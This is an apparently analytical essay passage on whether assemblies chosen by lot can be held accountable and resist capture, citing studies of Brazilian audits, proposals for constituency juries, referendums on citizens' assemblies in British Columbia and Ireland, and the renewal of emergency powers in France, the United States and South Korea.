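Brazil's audit lottery provides some evidence that the prospect of re-election reduces corruption. In 2011, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan reported that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their final term. The difference was larger where people had less access to information and courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that scrutiny can partly replace elections. However, career politicians in their last term may behave differently from citizens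 who never sought office.

Landa and Pevnick consider three safeguards and find problems with each. Members might resist out of civic duty, but this could cost them a lot of money. The state could punish misconduct, as ancient cities did, but cautious people might then refuse to serve, and those who accepted would be less like the public. Compulsory service would solve that problem, but Landa and Pevnick think it restricts freedom too much. Finally, a panel that resembles the public might protect the public's interests, but its members could still vote themselves generous pensions or serve a small interest group in return for later rewards.

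Cristina Lafont and Nadia Urbinati raise a different objection in *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024). According to Pénigaud de Mourgues, in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, their main objection is that a few people would impose their decisions on everyone else. This would be true even of an honest panel that nobody could bribe. Lafont and Urbinati would let a panel select and amend proposals if all citizens could then vote on them.

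Advocates of sortition reply that elections are a weak restraint, a complaint that Equality by Lot's *Landa and Pevnick invoke the magic of electoral accountability* (2022) makes in its title. *Constituency Juries* (2025) cites research from the United States and Europe suggesting that elected governments respond much more to the wealthy than to most citizens. But this doesn't show that panels chosen by lot would do better.

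Alexander Guerrero separates political accountability, the threat of losing office, from moral accountability for one's decisions. According to Greene (2026), in *Lottocracy*, Guerrero thinks that political accountability has little value by itself and that members chosen by lot can have moral accountability. Greene objects that the threat of losing office often encourages officials to take their moral duties seriously. Guerrero also proposes measures to stop members from trading votes for later jobs, but Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that these might work equally well for elected politicians.

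Pénigaud de Mourgues notes that members also answer informally to one another, and that an assembly with no electoral mandate would have to justify its decisions to keep the public's consent. These pressures should discourage crude favours, but an adversary who models the assembly better than its members do could give a captured member excellent public reasons for her vote.

*Constituency Juries* proposes using random selection to strengthen elections instead. About 50 randomly chosen constituents would question their representative every month, and could censure her or trigger a recall election. Service would be compulsory and last three months, with overlapping terms, so an adversary would have to keep gaining control of new jurors. Even then, it could only force a recall election. But it could use the threat of a recall to pressure an honest representative.

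### Whether the public accepts lot-chosen bodies

When the French politician Ségolène Royal suggested in 2006 that citizens' juries should scrutinise representatives, 59% of people polled were in favour and 34% against, according to *Constituency Juries*. Other politicians reacted so angrily that she withdrew the idea within a week. The poll was about juries that would evaluate politicians, a much smaller power than making laws.

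Voters have supported some citizens' assembly proposals in referendums and rejected others. In 2005, about 58% of voters in British Columbia supported a voting system designed by an assembly chosen by lot, just short of the 60% required. Only 39% supported it in a second referendum four years later. In Ireland, 66% voted in 2018 to remove the constitutional ban on abortion, as an assembly had recommended. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments that followed another assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording. Voters were judging particular proposals in each case, so the results don't show whether they would accept an assembly's decision without a referendum.

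The political theorist Hélène Landemore would require a legislature chosen by lot to submit its proposals to a referendum, democracy.community reports. An adversary would then have to win over the voters as well as the legislators.

### Limits on misuse

Automatic expiry helps only if renewal is difficult. *Permanent Emergency*, a 2026 post by Rost in a student law journal, describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions regulate how an emergency starts but leave its renewal open-ended. American presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over the Iran hostage crisis more than 40 times. France extended its state of emergency six times after the November 2015 terrorist attacks, then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. The post cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and expand.

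Requiring a different body to approve the renewal of emergency powers works only if that body can meet and the leader can't dissolve it. Hindenburg, for example, dissolved the Reichstag. It also matters whether the powers end or continue if the body doesn't vote. In France, a state of siege, a constitutional form of military emergency rule, ends after 12 days unless parliament extends it. If South Korea's martial law had expired after 48 hours without the Assembly's approval, Yoon couldn't have kept it in force by blockading the chamber. But he would still have had two days to arrest his opponents, and under the same rule, an invading army could end legitimate emergency powers by keeping the Assembly from meeting.

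Review afterwards works only if whoever misused the power has lost it and the courts are still independent. South Korean judges could try Yoon because he had failed. If a leader values a successful coup at 10 and the punishment for a failed one at −30, he will attempt it only if his chance of success is above 75%. He may never be that confident if he can't predict his own officers, but predicting them well would let him wait until his chance reaches 90%.
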